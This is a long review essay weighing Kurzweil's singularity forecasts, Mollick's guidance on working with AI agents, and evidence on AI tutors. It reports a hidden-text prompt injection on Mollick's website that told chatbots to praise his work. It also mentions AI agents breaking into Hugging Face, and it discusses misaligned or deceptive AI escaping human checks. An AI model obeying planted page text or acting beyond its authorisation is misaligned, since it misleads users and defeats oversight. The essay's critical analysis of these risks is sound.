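| AI as good as any person at any mental skill | 2029 | Much of what developers need to train it | Better training methods and data |
| Medicine that adds a year of life every year | About 2032 | Faster searches for drugs | Trials in people |
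| Brains linked to the cloud | 2030s | The cloud | Safe devices that reach vast numbers of neurons, and knowledge of how neurons represent thoughts |
| Copies of whole brains | Early 2040s | Machines to run them | A way to scan a living brain in enough detail |
| Minds expanded millions-fold | 2045 | About 93,000-fold since 2023 | The brain–cloud link, and people willing to use it |

The 2032 forecast is an example of the second kind of claim going far beyond the evidence. In Barcelona, Kurzweil said that people who look after their health get back about four months of life expectancy for each year they live, and that by about 2032 they will get back the whole year. He also said that life expectancy was 40 in 1900 and is now close to 80, which is an average gain of about four months a year. That trend has been roughly linear, but his forecast requires the yearly gain to triple in seven years.

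Kurzweil offered the COVID vaccine as a sign of how fast vaccines can now be found, because scientists had found it "in two days". But regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December 2020, after months of trials in tens of thousands of people. AI can shorten the design stage to almost nothing and still save only a small part of the total time. Kurzweil hopes simulation will speed up the trials too, but researchers would have to check any simulation against real patients before regulators relied on it.

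Sam Kean makes this point in general terms in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," he writes, because a plant takes time to grow however fast the farmer's computer runs. Kean also doubts the link between brain and cloud. Kurzweil wants to avoid surgery by sending billions of nanobots, robots too small to see, through the bloodstream into the brain, where they would install electrodes. Nobody has invented such robots. Kurzweil calls this method "noninvasive", a word Kean says the two of them define very differently.

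Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, makes a device that lets paralysed patients operate a computer, as other people do with a mouse. Kurzweil said in October 2024 that two patients had the implant, and by September 2026 roughly a dozen did, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. If the number kept growing sixfold every two years, more than 90,000 people would have implants in 2036, and Kurzweil could fairly say that exponential trends always look trivial at the start. But giving the device to more patients would not show that anyone was closer to adding new layers to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought.

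The startup in Oreskovic's title is Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises. It wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, which a magnetic cap would control from outside the skull. So far it has shown a cap that does not work and run some experiments on mice. Oreskovic thinks the technology is years from leaving the laboratory, if it ever does. At the company's event, Kurzweil said the aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain.

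### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast about AI itself looks much stronger. He recalls that most of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought human-level AI was possible but would take a hundred years. A 2018 survey of experts, which he cites in the book, gave a date of about 2060. In 2026, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years, a range that includes Kurzweil's date.

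Most other forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that the general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected much less progress than occurred. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly.

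In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

Who counts as an optimist depends partly on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it can do the mental tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" would be able to do everything the human mind can achieve, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional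 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Kurzweil's forecast is earlier than Legg's when both refer to the same kind of AI, though it sounds later. He jokes in the book that fast-moving forecasts have put him in the "slow-timelines camp". In October 2024 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that by human-level AI he means a system at least as good as any human at anything, which is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and Legg's interval still held, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, later than Kurzweil's date.

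Kurzweil has barely changed his predictions. He told Science Friday that human-level AI would probably come before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change that prediction and was sticking with 2045. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, when Musk predicted AGI for 2026, Kurzweil answered that people would not really be convinced that year and suggested "Maybe 2027, 2028". In Barcelona he called 2045 a conservative estimate.

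Using the word "singularity" for both forecasts obscures the difference between them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) asks whether the Singularity has begun, after AI systems helped prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis in November. It concludes that a threshold has been crossed, although human researchers still set the agenda. Kurzweil uses the word to mean a merger of human minds with AI, and proving a theorem doesn't bring that closer. The proof is therefore good evidence for his 2029 forecast but almost no evidence for the merger he predicts by 2045.

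### The dangers in "Peril"

Kurzweil's chapter on the dangers of technology, "Peril", is 20 pages long, while his chapter on how life keeps getting better is 84. A review in Regulation, the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, describes the four dangers he covers.

Kurzweil starts with the good news that the number of active nuclear warheads has fallen from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440 now. He thinks AI could make it less likely that a faulty sensor leads command systems to launch them. The reviewer objects that he ignores the risk of an AI starting a nuclear war. He comes close to discussing that risk in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an article he adapted from the book for TIME. He asks there how much freedom people should give an AI told to stop an incoming nuclear attack, and warns that an AI capable of doing so could also attack.

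He argues that a fast response could defend against engineered viruses. Scientists could read a new virus's genetic code in about a day, and AI could help them design vaccines and treatments soon afterwards.

The extreme danger from nanotechnology is "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control and consume everything around them. Kurzweil proposes an immune system of defensive nanobots, or "blue goo". The reviewer notes that it would need to be in place worldwide before the gray goo started to spread. The danger is awkward for the rest of the book, because the merger Kurzweil predicts needs mature nanotechnology to put billions of robots into people's brains, and that technology is the source of one of the four catastrophes he describes.

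For AI, he distinguishes three kinds of failure. In misuse, the AI does what its operators want, and they want to hurt people. In outer misalignment, the programmers have good aims but give the AI instructions that fail to capture them, so it does harm by following the instructions. In inner misalignment, the AI learns to reach its goal by methods that nobody wanted.

His answer to the first three dangers is largely to use better technology, including AI, for defence. That works less well when AI is the danger, because people would first need to trust the defending AI. In the TIME article, he admits that people "simply won't have the capacity" to understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI. He compares such an AI to a Go program far better than any human champion. Even if the program explained its moves, he says, the best player in the world would not entirely follow them without "a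 cybernetic enhancement".

The technical research Kurzweil finds promising is called "eliciting latent knowledge". It aims to make an AI report everything relevant it knows when asked a question, not just what the person would like to hear. If it succeeded, people could ask an AI about its plans and believe the answer. This is a sensible choice because it deals with misalignment directly, but he presents it as a line of research, not a solution.

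He also relies on the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference he attended in 2017. Two of them are that people should be able to find out why an AI caused harm, and that nations should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Kurzweil acknowledges the pressures against these aims. Superintelligence could decide a war, so military powers have strong reasons to race for it and neglect safety. He notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken a pledge against weapons that choose their own targets. He draws some comfort from the European Union's AI Act and from the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised in 2023 to put safe development first.

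He says people should be "cautiously optimistic". He grew up among people who thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and it did not happen. His optimism is more guarded than his predicted dates suggest. In the book's introduction, he writes that people will transform life for the better by 2045 if they meet the challenges ahead, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question".

Nathaniel Rich focused on that condition in a review for The New York Times, which Picciano reproduces in full in *New Book*. Rich wrote that the "if" contains "libraries of unwritten ethics volumes", along with manifestoes and Supreme Court opinions. He also quoted Kurzweil's view that society will adapt to risks as a technology spreads, and commented that optimism taken this far becomes fatalism. That criticism fits the sentence Rich quotes, but it is a little unfair to "Peril", where Kurzweil names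 specific dangers and defences.

### What Kurzweil changed after 2005

When the first book appeared, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called it a good book that failed to deal with the dangers of AI (Hibbard 2005, *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*). Kurzweil had described in detail the disasters that genetic engineering and nanobots could cause, along with defences against them, but his section on dangers had no such scenario for AI.

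Kurzweil has partly answered this by identifying the three kinds of failure and warning that an arms race could make developers neglect alignment. In 2005, he wrote that no purely technical strategy could work against a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always get round the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that people could design the greater intelligence so that it did not want to get round them. Alignment research now has that aim, and Kurzweil has come to accept it.

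He has kept two arguments that Hibbard attacked. One is that AI will reflect human values because "it will be us". Hibbard asked, "But which of us?", and expected the wealthy and powerful to get the new intelligence first, and everyone else to get it later "if they allow it". He thought that without regulation, the gap in intelligence between some people and others could become wider than the gap between people and their pets today.

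The other is that the free market will steer AI towards good ends, because developers make it to solve real problems and customers must accept each step. Hibbard pointed out that nobody would want an open market in nuclear weapons, although people build those too. Kurzweil had also just argued in The New York Times, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, against publishing the genetic code of the 1918 flu virus, so he evidently did not trust open access in that case. His 2024 appeal to the nuclear precedent has the same weakness. People have so far avoided nuclear war without relying on a market, since only a few governments hold the weapons, and treaties and inspections limit them.

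### Merger as a safety plan

Others have taken merger seriously as a defence. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed responses to the danger of advanced AI and listed merging with machines, alongside regulation, among the most promising medium-term proposals. If people cannot control something much cleverer than they are, they could try becoming cleverer themselves. For example, a brain implant might help the Go champion understand the program's moves.

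On Kurzweil's own timeline, the merger would come too late to help people control the first human-level AI. He expects AI to match any person by 2029, the brain–cloud link to arrive during the 2030s, and human thought to become mostly nonbiological only by the late 2030s. If the link arrived in 2035, people would have to control human-level and then superhuman AI with ordinary brains for six years, while the computing that a dollar buys grew another 23-fold. They would reach the merger only if they kept control by other means, such as alignment research, testing and law. Merger might still help them with the even stronger AI that came later.

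Kurzweil would answer that progress will be fast but not sudden. When Diamandis asked him whether AI would improve itself in an explosion, he said no, and that growth would be exponential. Gradual growth gives people time to notice problems and respond, but it still leaves a gap between human-level AI and the brain link. If human-level AI arrives early, in 2027, and the brain link still arrives in 2035, that gap will be eight years instead of six.

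AI might shorten the wait by speeding up brain science, and Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces. But people would then have to trust that AI to design devices to go inside their heads before their minds were enhanced enough to check its work.

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese argues that humans and AI are safest when they are roughly equal. To close the gap between them, he proposes that each round of improvement in AI include raising human intelligence before the next round begins. AI developers would then have to wait for brain surgery and medical trials every time. Kurzweil would not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and Cortese's plan could easily require pauses of many years. Without something like it, however, there is no reason to expect brains to keep up with AI.

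Even after a merger, the human part of the mind might not be in charge. By Kurzweil's figures, neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital chips at several billion, about ten million times faster. He expects the nonbiological part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part in the 2030s. In the TIME article, he asks where human decision-making will be when people think largely with nonbiological systems. He concludes that people should stop relying on the distinction between humans and AI and concentrate on making AI safe. That is good advice, but it means AI has to be aligned before people merge with it, so merging can't substitute for alignment.

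In Barcelona he said that people with a brain link would not know whether an answer came from their own brain or from the AI. He meant this as a benefit, but it could be a serious loss for safety. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can ignore it, but may not think to question an idea that seems to be their own. If the AI part were misaligned, the merger might therefore remove the last check on it, which is the person's own judgment.

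People who enhance themselves with AI could also end their own lives without knowing it. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Kurzweil, also quoted in the article, thinks that expanding how they think is simply what humans do. Philosophers have not settled which of them is right, and a safety plan that works only if Kurzweil is right about personal identity carries a large extra risk.

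Kurzweil's best argument does not depend on brain implants. AI "did not come from Mars", he told Fortune. People made it from human language and for human purposes, and they already use it to extend their thinking. He has a point, because a language model learns from an enormous record of what people value, which makes it much less alien than the machines that many earlier writers imagined. But human culture also includes deceit and theft, and an AI can learn what people value without acting on it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also learned from human writing. Kean adds that a shared culture does not mean shared ways of thinking. Kurzweil himself describes AI's methods as "arcane" and very different from human thought, which makes Kean doubt that anyone could easily connect the two.

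When the Barcelona interviewer asked whether people would lose control of AI, Kurzweil said that information was getting more positive and that earlier concerns had "actually been overcome". He had just pointed out that chatbots make up facts less often than they used to. His answer addresses accuracy rather than control, and an AI that gets its facts right could pursue an unwanted goal more effectively.

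Kurzweil's remaining safeguard is to spread AI's powers widely, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. The reviewers' most persuasive criticisms are of this idea, and they come from different political directions. Honigmann calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". Kurzweil thinks people are mistaken to expect wealthy elites to hoard the gains, and Honigmann asks whether he has ever met any. The Cato Institute's reviewer shares Kurzweil's dislike of heavy regulation but worries that he is naive, especially about governments that would use AI to watch and censor their own citizens.

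The New Republic's reviewer picked out the example in Kurzweil's book most relevant to merging with AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, once worked on a device to turn brain waves into language, and its prototype could predict with 97% accuracy the words users were thinking. Kurzweil expresses only disappointment that Meta stopped the project. If people did most of their thinking in the cloud, a company like Meta would own the computers they were thinking on, so it would not need to predict their words.

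## Does working with AI as a partner deliver what the guidebooks promise?

In *Co-Intelligence* (2024), Ethan Mollick advises people to treat a language model as a colleague, give it plenty of work and check what it produces. In *Co-Existence* (October 2026), he updates this advice for AI agents, which can do hours of work before anyone looks at the result. Experiments support the 2024 advice fairly well when the AI can do the task and the person can tell whether it has succeeded. There is much less evidence that people can safely hand whole jobs over to AI.

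### Four rules for working with a chatbot

Mollick builds *Co-Intelligence* around four rules:

1. Always invite AI to the table. People should try it on everything they do, to learn where it helps and where it fails.
2. Be the human in the loop. AI needs someone with judgment and expertise to catch its mistakes.
3. Treat AI like a person, but tell it what kind of person it is, such as a patient tutor or a sceptical investor.
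4. Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use.

The first rule follows from the jagged frontier, the uneven edge of what AI does well. The website for *Co-Existence* shows the frontier as a zigzag wall on a map, where tasks that are harder for people lie further from the centre. In 2026, the tasks inside the wall include winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad and writing legal briefs as good as an expensive attorney's. Tasks outside it include reliably counting the objects in a picture, staying consistent through a long conversation and knowing when to say "I don't know". Nobody can give workers a map of their own jobs, so they have to learn what AI does well by trial and error. Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that his argument "has always been to use it for everything".

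When an AI gives no warning that a task is beyond it, the person using it has to notice, which is why Mollick wants a human in the loop.

Mollick's advice to treat AI like a person makes that harder. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, this habit can lead users to give a system more authority than it deserves. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read colleague may stop checking its facts. Mollick recommends the habit because it lets users tell the AI what kind of person to be, but they can assign it a role without thinking of it as a person.

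The fourth rule has held up best. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, 19 of which can run on a modern smartphone.

### One memo, three ways

*Co-Intelligence* describes two ways of sharing work with AI. A centaur does some parts of a job and gives the others to the AI. A cyborg passes the work back and forth with the AI until it is hard to say who did what. *Co-Existence* adds the conjurer, who summons agents to do a whole task and judges the result. Mollick explains that the older methods keep a person in the loop, "but you can only be in so many loops at once".

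Suppose a manager must recommend which of a company's three brands to expand. She has a spreadsheet of sales and notes from a dozen staff interviews. The first brand looks best in the spreadsheet, but one employee mentions that most of its growth came from a single large order that won't be repeated.

As a centaur, she reads the interviews herself and asks the AI to calculate each brand's growth. She checks a few of its sums by hand. The sums are correct, but she has read about the large order and knows that it makes the answer misleading, so she asks the AI to leave it out.

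As a cyborg, she pastes in the notes, asks for a summary, rewrites a paragraph and asks the AI to criticize her argument. She reads every sentence of the memo but perhaps not every interview. She will learn of the order if the AI includes it in the summary, or if something looks odd enough that she rereads the notes.

As a conjurer, she gives the agents the whole folder and asks for a recommendation. They return a polished memo with charts. Even if they have missed the order, every sentence in the memo may be true and every sum correct. To find the mistake, she would have to read the interviews, which is much of the work she delegated.

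She therefore checks the AI's work less effectively as she moves from centaur to conjurer, mainly because she knows less about the material. Lydia Arnold, who works in education, gives a real example in *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)* (2026). Arnold used the AI search tool Perplexity to help sort a list of work tasks into Mollick's three categories. It sometimes confused his terms, and Arnold caught the errors after reading the book. Her list also includes tasks she gives to AI as a conjurer, such as summarising long emails, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell what it left out.

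Agents may also read things that their users never see. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick admits that he hid a message on his old website in text the same colour as the background. It instructed any AI reading the page to say that "AIs everywhere greatly respect their work". For a while, chatbots often mentioned respecting his and his family's work, and people who asked for a report on him could have received this praise without knowing that he had written it. He says such tricks no longer work.

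Mollick wrote the first draft of every chapter of *Co-Existence* himself, because readers expect an author's own views and he thinks AI writes long texts badly. He had several models check his facts, and he read every paper he cited. He was happy to let agents build the book's website. That division is sensible because he could see at a glance whether he liked a web page. He also had agents make the charts in his October post, often just telling them to "make it better". Checking a chart takes more than judging its looks, though, since confirming that 180 models really outperform GPT-4 takes research. He acknowledges that conjuring work this way brings new risks "as we lose control over what, exactly, the AI is doing".

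### The experiment with consultants

Mollick helped run the experiment that made the jagged frontier famous. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were tested. The results first circulated in September 2023 and were published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so its figures are out of date as a guide to current models.

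Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. About half the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. The other 373 had a case much like the manager's memo. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, and details in the interviews changed the answer suggested by the spreadsheet.

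| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe project** | | | |
| Average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

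On the shoe project, GPT-4 raised quality by 32% on average. Everyone gained, but consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the practice task gained most. But when design students with footwear experience graded the shoe ideas for creativity, people with GPT-4 scored only 12% to 14% higher than people without it.

Using GPT-4 lowered consultants' accuracy on the brand case by an average of 19 percentage points. The researchers had partly arranged this. After testing tasks beforehand, they chose ones that GPT-4 did well for the shoe project and built the brand case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and files. The experiment therefore can't show how much office work lies on each side of the frontier, and it included only one task on the far side. But it did find that highly trained people doing a familiar kind of work often failed to notice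 which side they were on.

Training may have made this worse. Consultants trained to write better prompts were right 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 without the training, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the training made people trust the tool more without making them better at judging when to trust it.

The coherence scores are the most worrying result for conjurers. Graders who did not know the right answer judged how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. People with GPT-4 scored higher even when they were wrong. By the paper's estimates, a wrong answer written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while a correct answer written without it scored about 6. A manager who judges delegated work by how well it reads would have tended to prefer those wrong answers.

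### What newer trials add

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then gave everyone further work to do without AI. The assistant improved people's work on the main task and narrowed the gap between more and less educated people. But education still affected how effectively people used the AI and how well they worked alone afterwards, so the assistant had not given them all the skills behind the better work.

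In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found a different kind of inequality when they asked people to teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. The model raised performance on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The people who did best were good at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them. People who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI.

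This supports Mollick's belief that using AI is a skill and that checking is a large part of it. It doesn't show that people learn the skill by using AI for everything, which is the assumption behind his first rule. Some may just get used to trusting it. Anand and Idan had more success with structure, with results varying less when people were given maps of the concepts they were studying.

Rules for how to work with AI can also make the results worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft, reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer. Everyone had the same AI tool, but some employees worked in pairs and had to follow a set procedure for using it together. Those pairs produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than people who used the tool as they liked. Other employees received training that presented AI as a "thought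 partner", and the best documents in that group were better than the best elsewhere. Mollick could fairly cite this as support for his partnership idea, but the benefit appeared among the best documents, so the training may have done little for a typical employee. Microsoft also sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in the findings.

These trials broadly support the 2024 advice to try AI, learn its limits and keep checking. They provide little evidence about conjuring, because participants worked alongside an assistant rather than handing whole jobs to agents.

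Mollick relies mostly on measurements of what AI can do alone. The evaluator METR estimated how much human work a model could complete from a single prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. By Mollick's account, the figure rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, or about eight doublings. METR then said its methods could no longer measure the newest models accurately.

A success rate of 50% is a low standard for office work. Someone who delegated ten 17-hour jobs at that rate should expect about five to fail. If checking a job takes a tenth as long as doing it, checking all ten would take 17 hours, or about two working days. That still saves a lot of time compared with 170 hours, but only if the manager actually does the checking. Newer models fail less often, so checking feels less necessary, but the remaining mistakes become harder to find.

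Counting output can overstate gains in productivity. Mollick reports that AI writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that each of its developers ships eight times as much as before. A reader with software development experience replied that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity unless someone has carefully reviewed the code and removed the bloat. Counting memos is a poor measure for the same reason.

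### Will people still be able to check?

Someone who delegates a kind of work for years may lose the skill needed to judge it. Mollick raised a version of this worry in 2024. *Living and working with AI*, a reader's notes on *Co-Intelligence*, includes his argument that AI's biggest danger to education is that it may damage the "hidden system of apprenticeship" that follows formal schooling. Junior staff learn by doing dull tasks and having a senior colleague correct them. If the senior colleague gives those tasks to AI instead, junior staff don't learn to spot its errors.

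Some of the few direct tests of skill loss come from medicine, though they involve software that spots growths on video of the bowel, not language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop.

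In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a growth at least five millimetres across in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss.

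A moderate loss of skill would fit both results, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. After adjustment, the Polish doctors' odds of finding a growth fell by somewhere between 11% and 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, the plausible range runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

Neither offers much reassurance to someone who hands whole tasks to AI. A doctor using this software keeps practising, because the doctor still moves the camera and watches the screen throughout, but a manager who has agents write every memo gets no practice at writing them. Mollick recognises that people should sometimes refuse AI's help, and he names this as one of the questions behind *Co-Existence*. A reasonable rule would be to keep doing some of the work by hand in any field where one has to judge the AI's output, much as airline pilots keep up their manual flying.

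### How the books treat catastrophe

Mollick devotes a 19-page chapter near the start of *Co-Intelligence*, "Aligning the Alien", to misalignment. He introduces the problem with a thought experiment that he credits to Bostrom, about an AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense, to illustrate that nothing guarantees an AI will share human ethics. According to expanding.mind's outline of the book, he also covers estimates of a 2% to 12% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, along with bias, the limits of training models on human feedback, and tricks that get around their safeguards.

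In "AI as Our Future", the last chapter before the epilogue, Mollick sets out four possible futures. AI might stop improving, improve slowly, keep improving exponentially, or become a "machine god" that ends human dominance. In the passage that *Living and working with AI* quotes, he calls slow and exponential growth "more likely" than the other two, and describes both as worlds where AI is everywhere but "very much in human control". He concludes that people should worry less about one giant apocalypse and more about "many small catastrophes".

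Slow growth could last a long time, but exponential growth leads to the future with the machine god unless something slows it, because an AI that keeps doubling what it can do will eventually surpass the best humans. Mollick now writes that "we are living in an exponential", so by his own account the world is on that path. The book's website seems consistent with this, since it presents *Co-Existence* as a guide to the "strange in-between years before whatever comes next". Such a guide can be very useful, but it doesn't give readers a reason to expect that humans will stay in control afterwards.

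A catastrophe's size matters as well as its likelihood. At today's population, a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies amounts to about 16 million expected deaths. Small catastrophes could add up to more than that, but Mollick would need to show that they do.

Most reviewers were content with Mollick's focus. Kirkus Reviews gave *Co-Intelligence* a star and said it was concerned with the "practical, near-term implications" of AI. The Wall Street Journal's *Learning to Live With AI* (2024) called the book "a solid explainer" and its rules "smart and well-informed", and advised readers to skip the background and start with the rules in chapter three. The reviewer opened with the 12% estimate, then noted that 2100 is more than three-quarters of a century away and that AI can be a helpful partner in the short term. But the estimate covers every year up to 2100, including the near ones.

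The sharpest objection came from a short, otherwise friendly review on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* does not object to the book's focus on business, but calls Mollick's reasons for avoiding existential risk "not compelling". In the reviewer's paraphrase, the risk is very uncertain and dwelling on it makes people feel powerless. The reviewer replies that it might just as well spur them to act, and notes that Mollick urges readers to get involved in smaller AI issues so that others don't decide their future for them. Much the same companies are involved in those issues and in existential risk. The review compares Mollick to an author who writes about air pollution and wildfires but leaves out climate change because it would be disempowering.

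In a post, Arnold calls *Co-Existence* "a brilliant text" but says the post applies one of the book's ideas and is not a review. The most serious criticism of the book may be Mollick's own remark about losing control. In 2024 his second rule was that people should stay in the loop, but in 2026 he calls a method that takes them out of most of it "the most powerful way to use AI".

### Is extinction "stealing all the attention"?

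Mollick restated his case in an interview with Axios, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he said, but he had "1,000 other things" on his mind that were already going to happen. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and more thought about a technology that is damaging schools and could become a universal tutor. He said that if panic about AI settles on the idea that it will kill everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

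Others had made this complaint before him. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public assesses risk, responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so the more they fear extinction, the less they worry about jobs or bias.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. Everyone then rated various dangers and benefits of AI. The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not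 consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did give Mollick some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants and found no such effect. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines had made people think AI more capable of immediate harm as well.

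That is good evidence against the idea that an individual's worry is fixed. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, arguing that one concern about AI usually strengthens another. For example, the signers of the 2023 pause letter worried about both job losses and losing control of civilization.

Experts do not seem to have fixed on extinction, or any other single risk, either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk votes from 12.5% of them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities in AI itself received 21.6%.

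Mollick could reply that these studies measure the wrong thing. Reading five headlines in 2024 is very different from living through the autumn of 2026, when staff at leading AI companies were warning in public that their products might kill everyone. A person can also rate every danger highly on a questionnaire, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, what regulators pay attention to, or which experts they listen to.

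Even there, somebody would have to show that talk of extinction was the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the claim, that such talk creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the fear. It grants that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. If that is the problem, people who worry about jobs and people who worry about extinction have the same opponents, and Mollick would do better to ask those worried about extinction for help than to ask them to talk less.

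## Have AI tutors transformed education as promised?

Mollick thinks AI could become a universal tutor. Salman Khan promised one in *Brave New Words* (2024), and his nonprofit, Khan Academy, had already put an early version into schools. His forecast is easier to check than most of the optimists' promises, because schools routinely test what children have learned. By the autumn of 2026, researchers had run several large experiments on AI tutors, including a two-year trial of Khan Academy's tutor.

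### A tutor for every child

Khan argues that one-to-one tutoring works far better than ordinary teaching but is too expensive for most families and schools, and that AI makes it cheap. His confidence in tutoring comes partly from experience, and *Review of Brave new words* (Garlikov, 2026) quotes his account of it. Around 2002 Khan, then a hedge-fund analyst, taught maths to his young cousin Nadia by phone and instant message. Within a year he was tutoring nearly a dozen cousins. He wrote practice software for them and later recorded lessons for YouTube, which strangers used because they could not pay for a tutor. Khan Academy grew out of this and now has more than 150 million learners, by his count. He wants AI to give each of them "the kind of tutor Aristotle was to Alexander the Great", someone who knows what a student understands and what motivates them.

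Khan takes the size of the benefit from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that the average tutored student scored two standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class. A gain that large would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 98th (Khan's book says the 96th). Bloom called this the "2 sigma problem" (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation) because no school system could pay for enough tutors for all its students.

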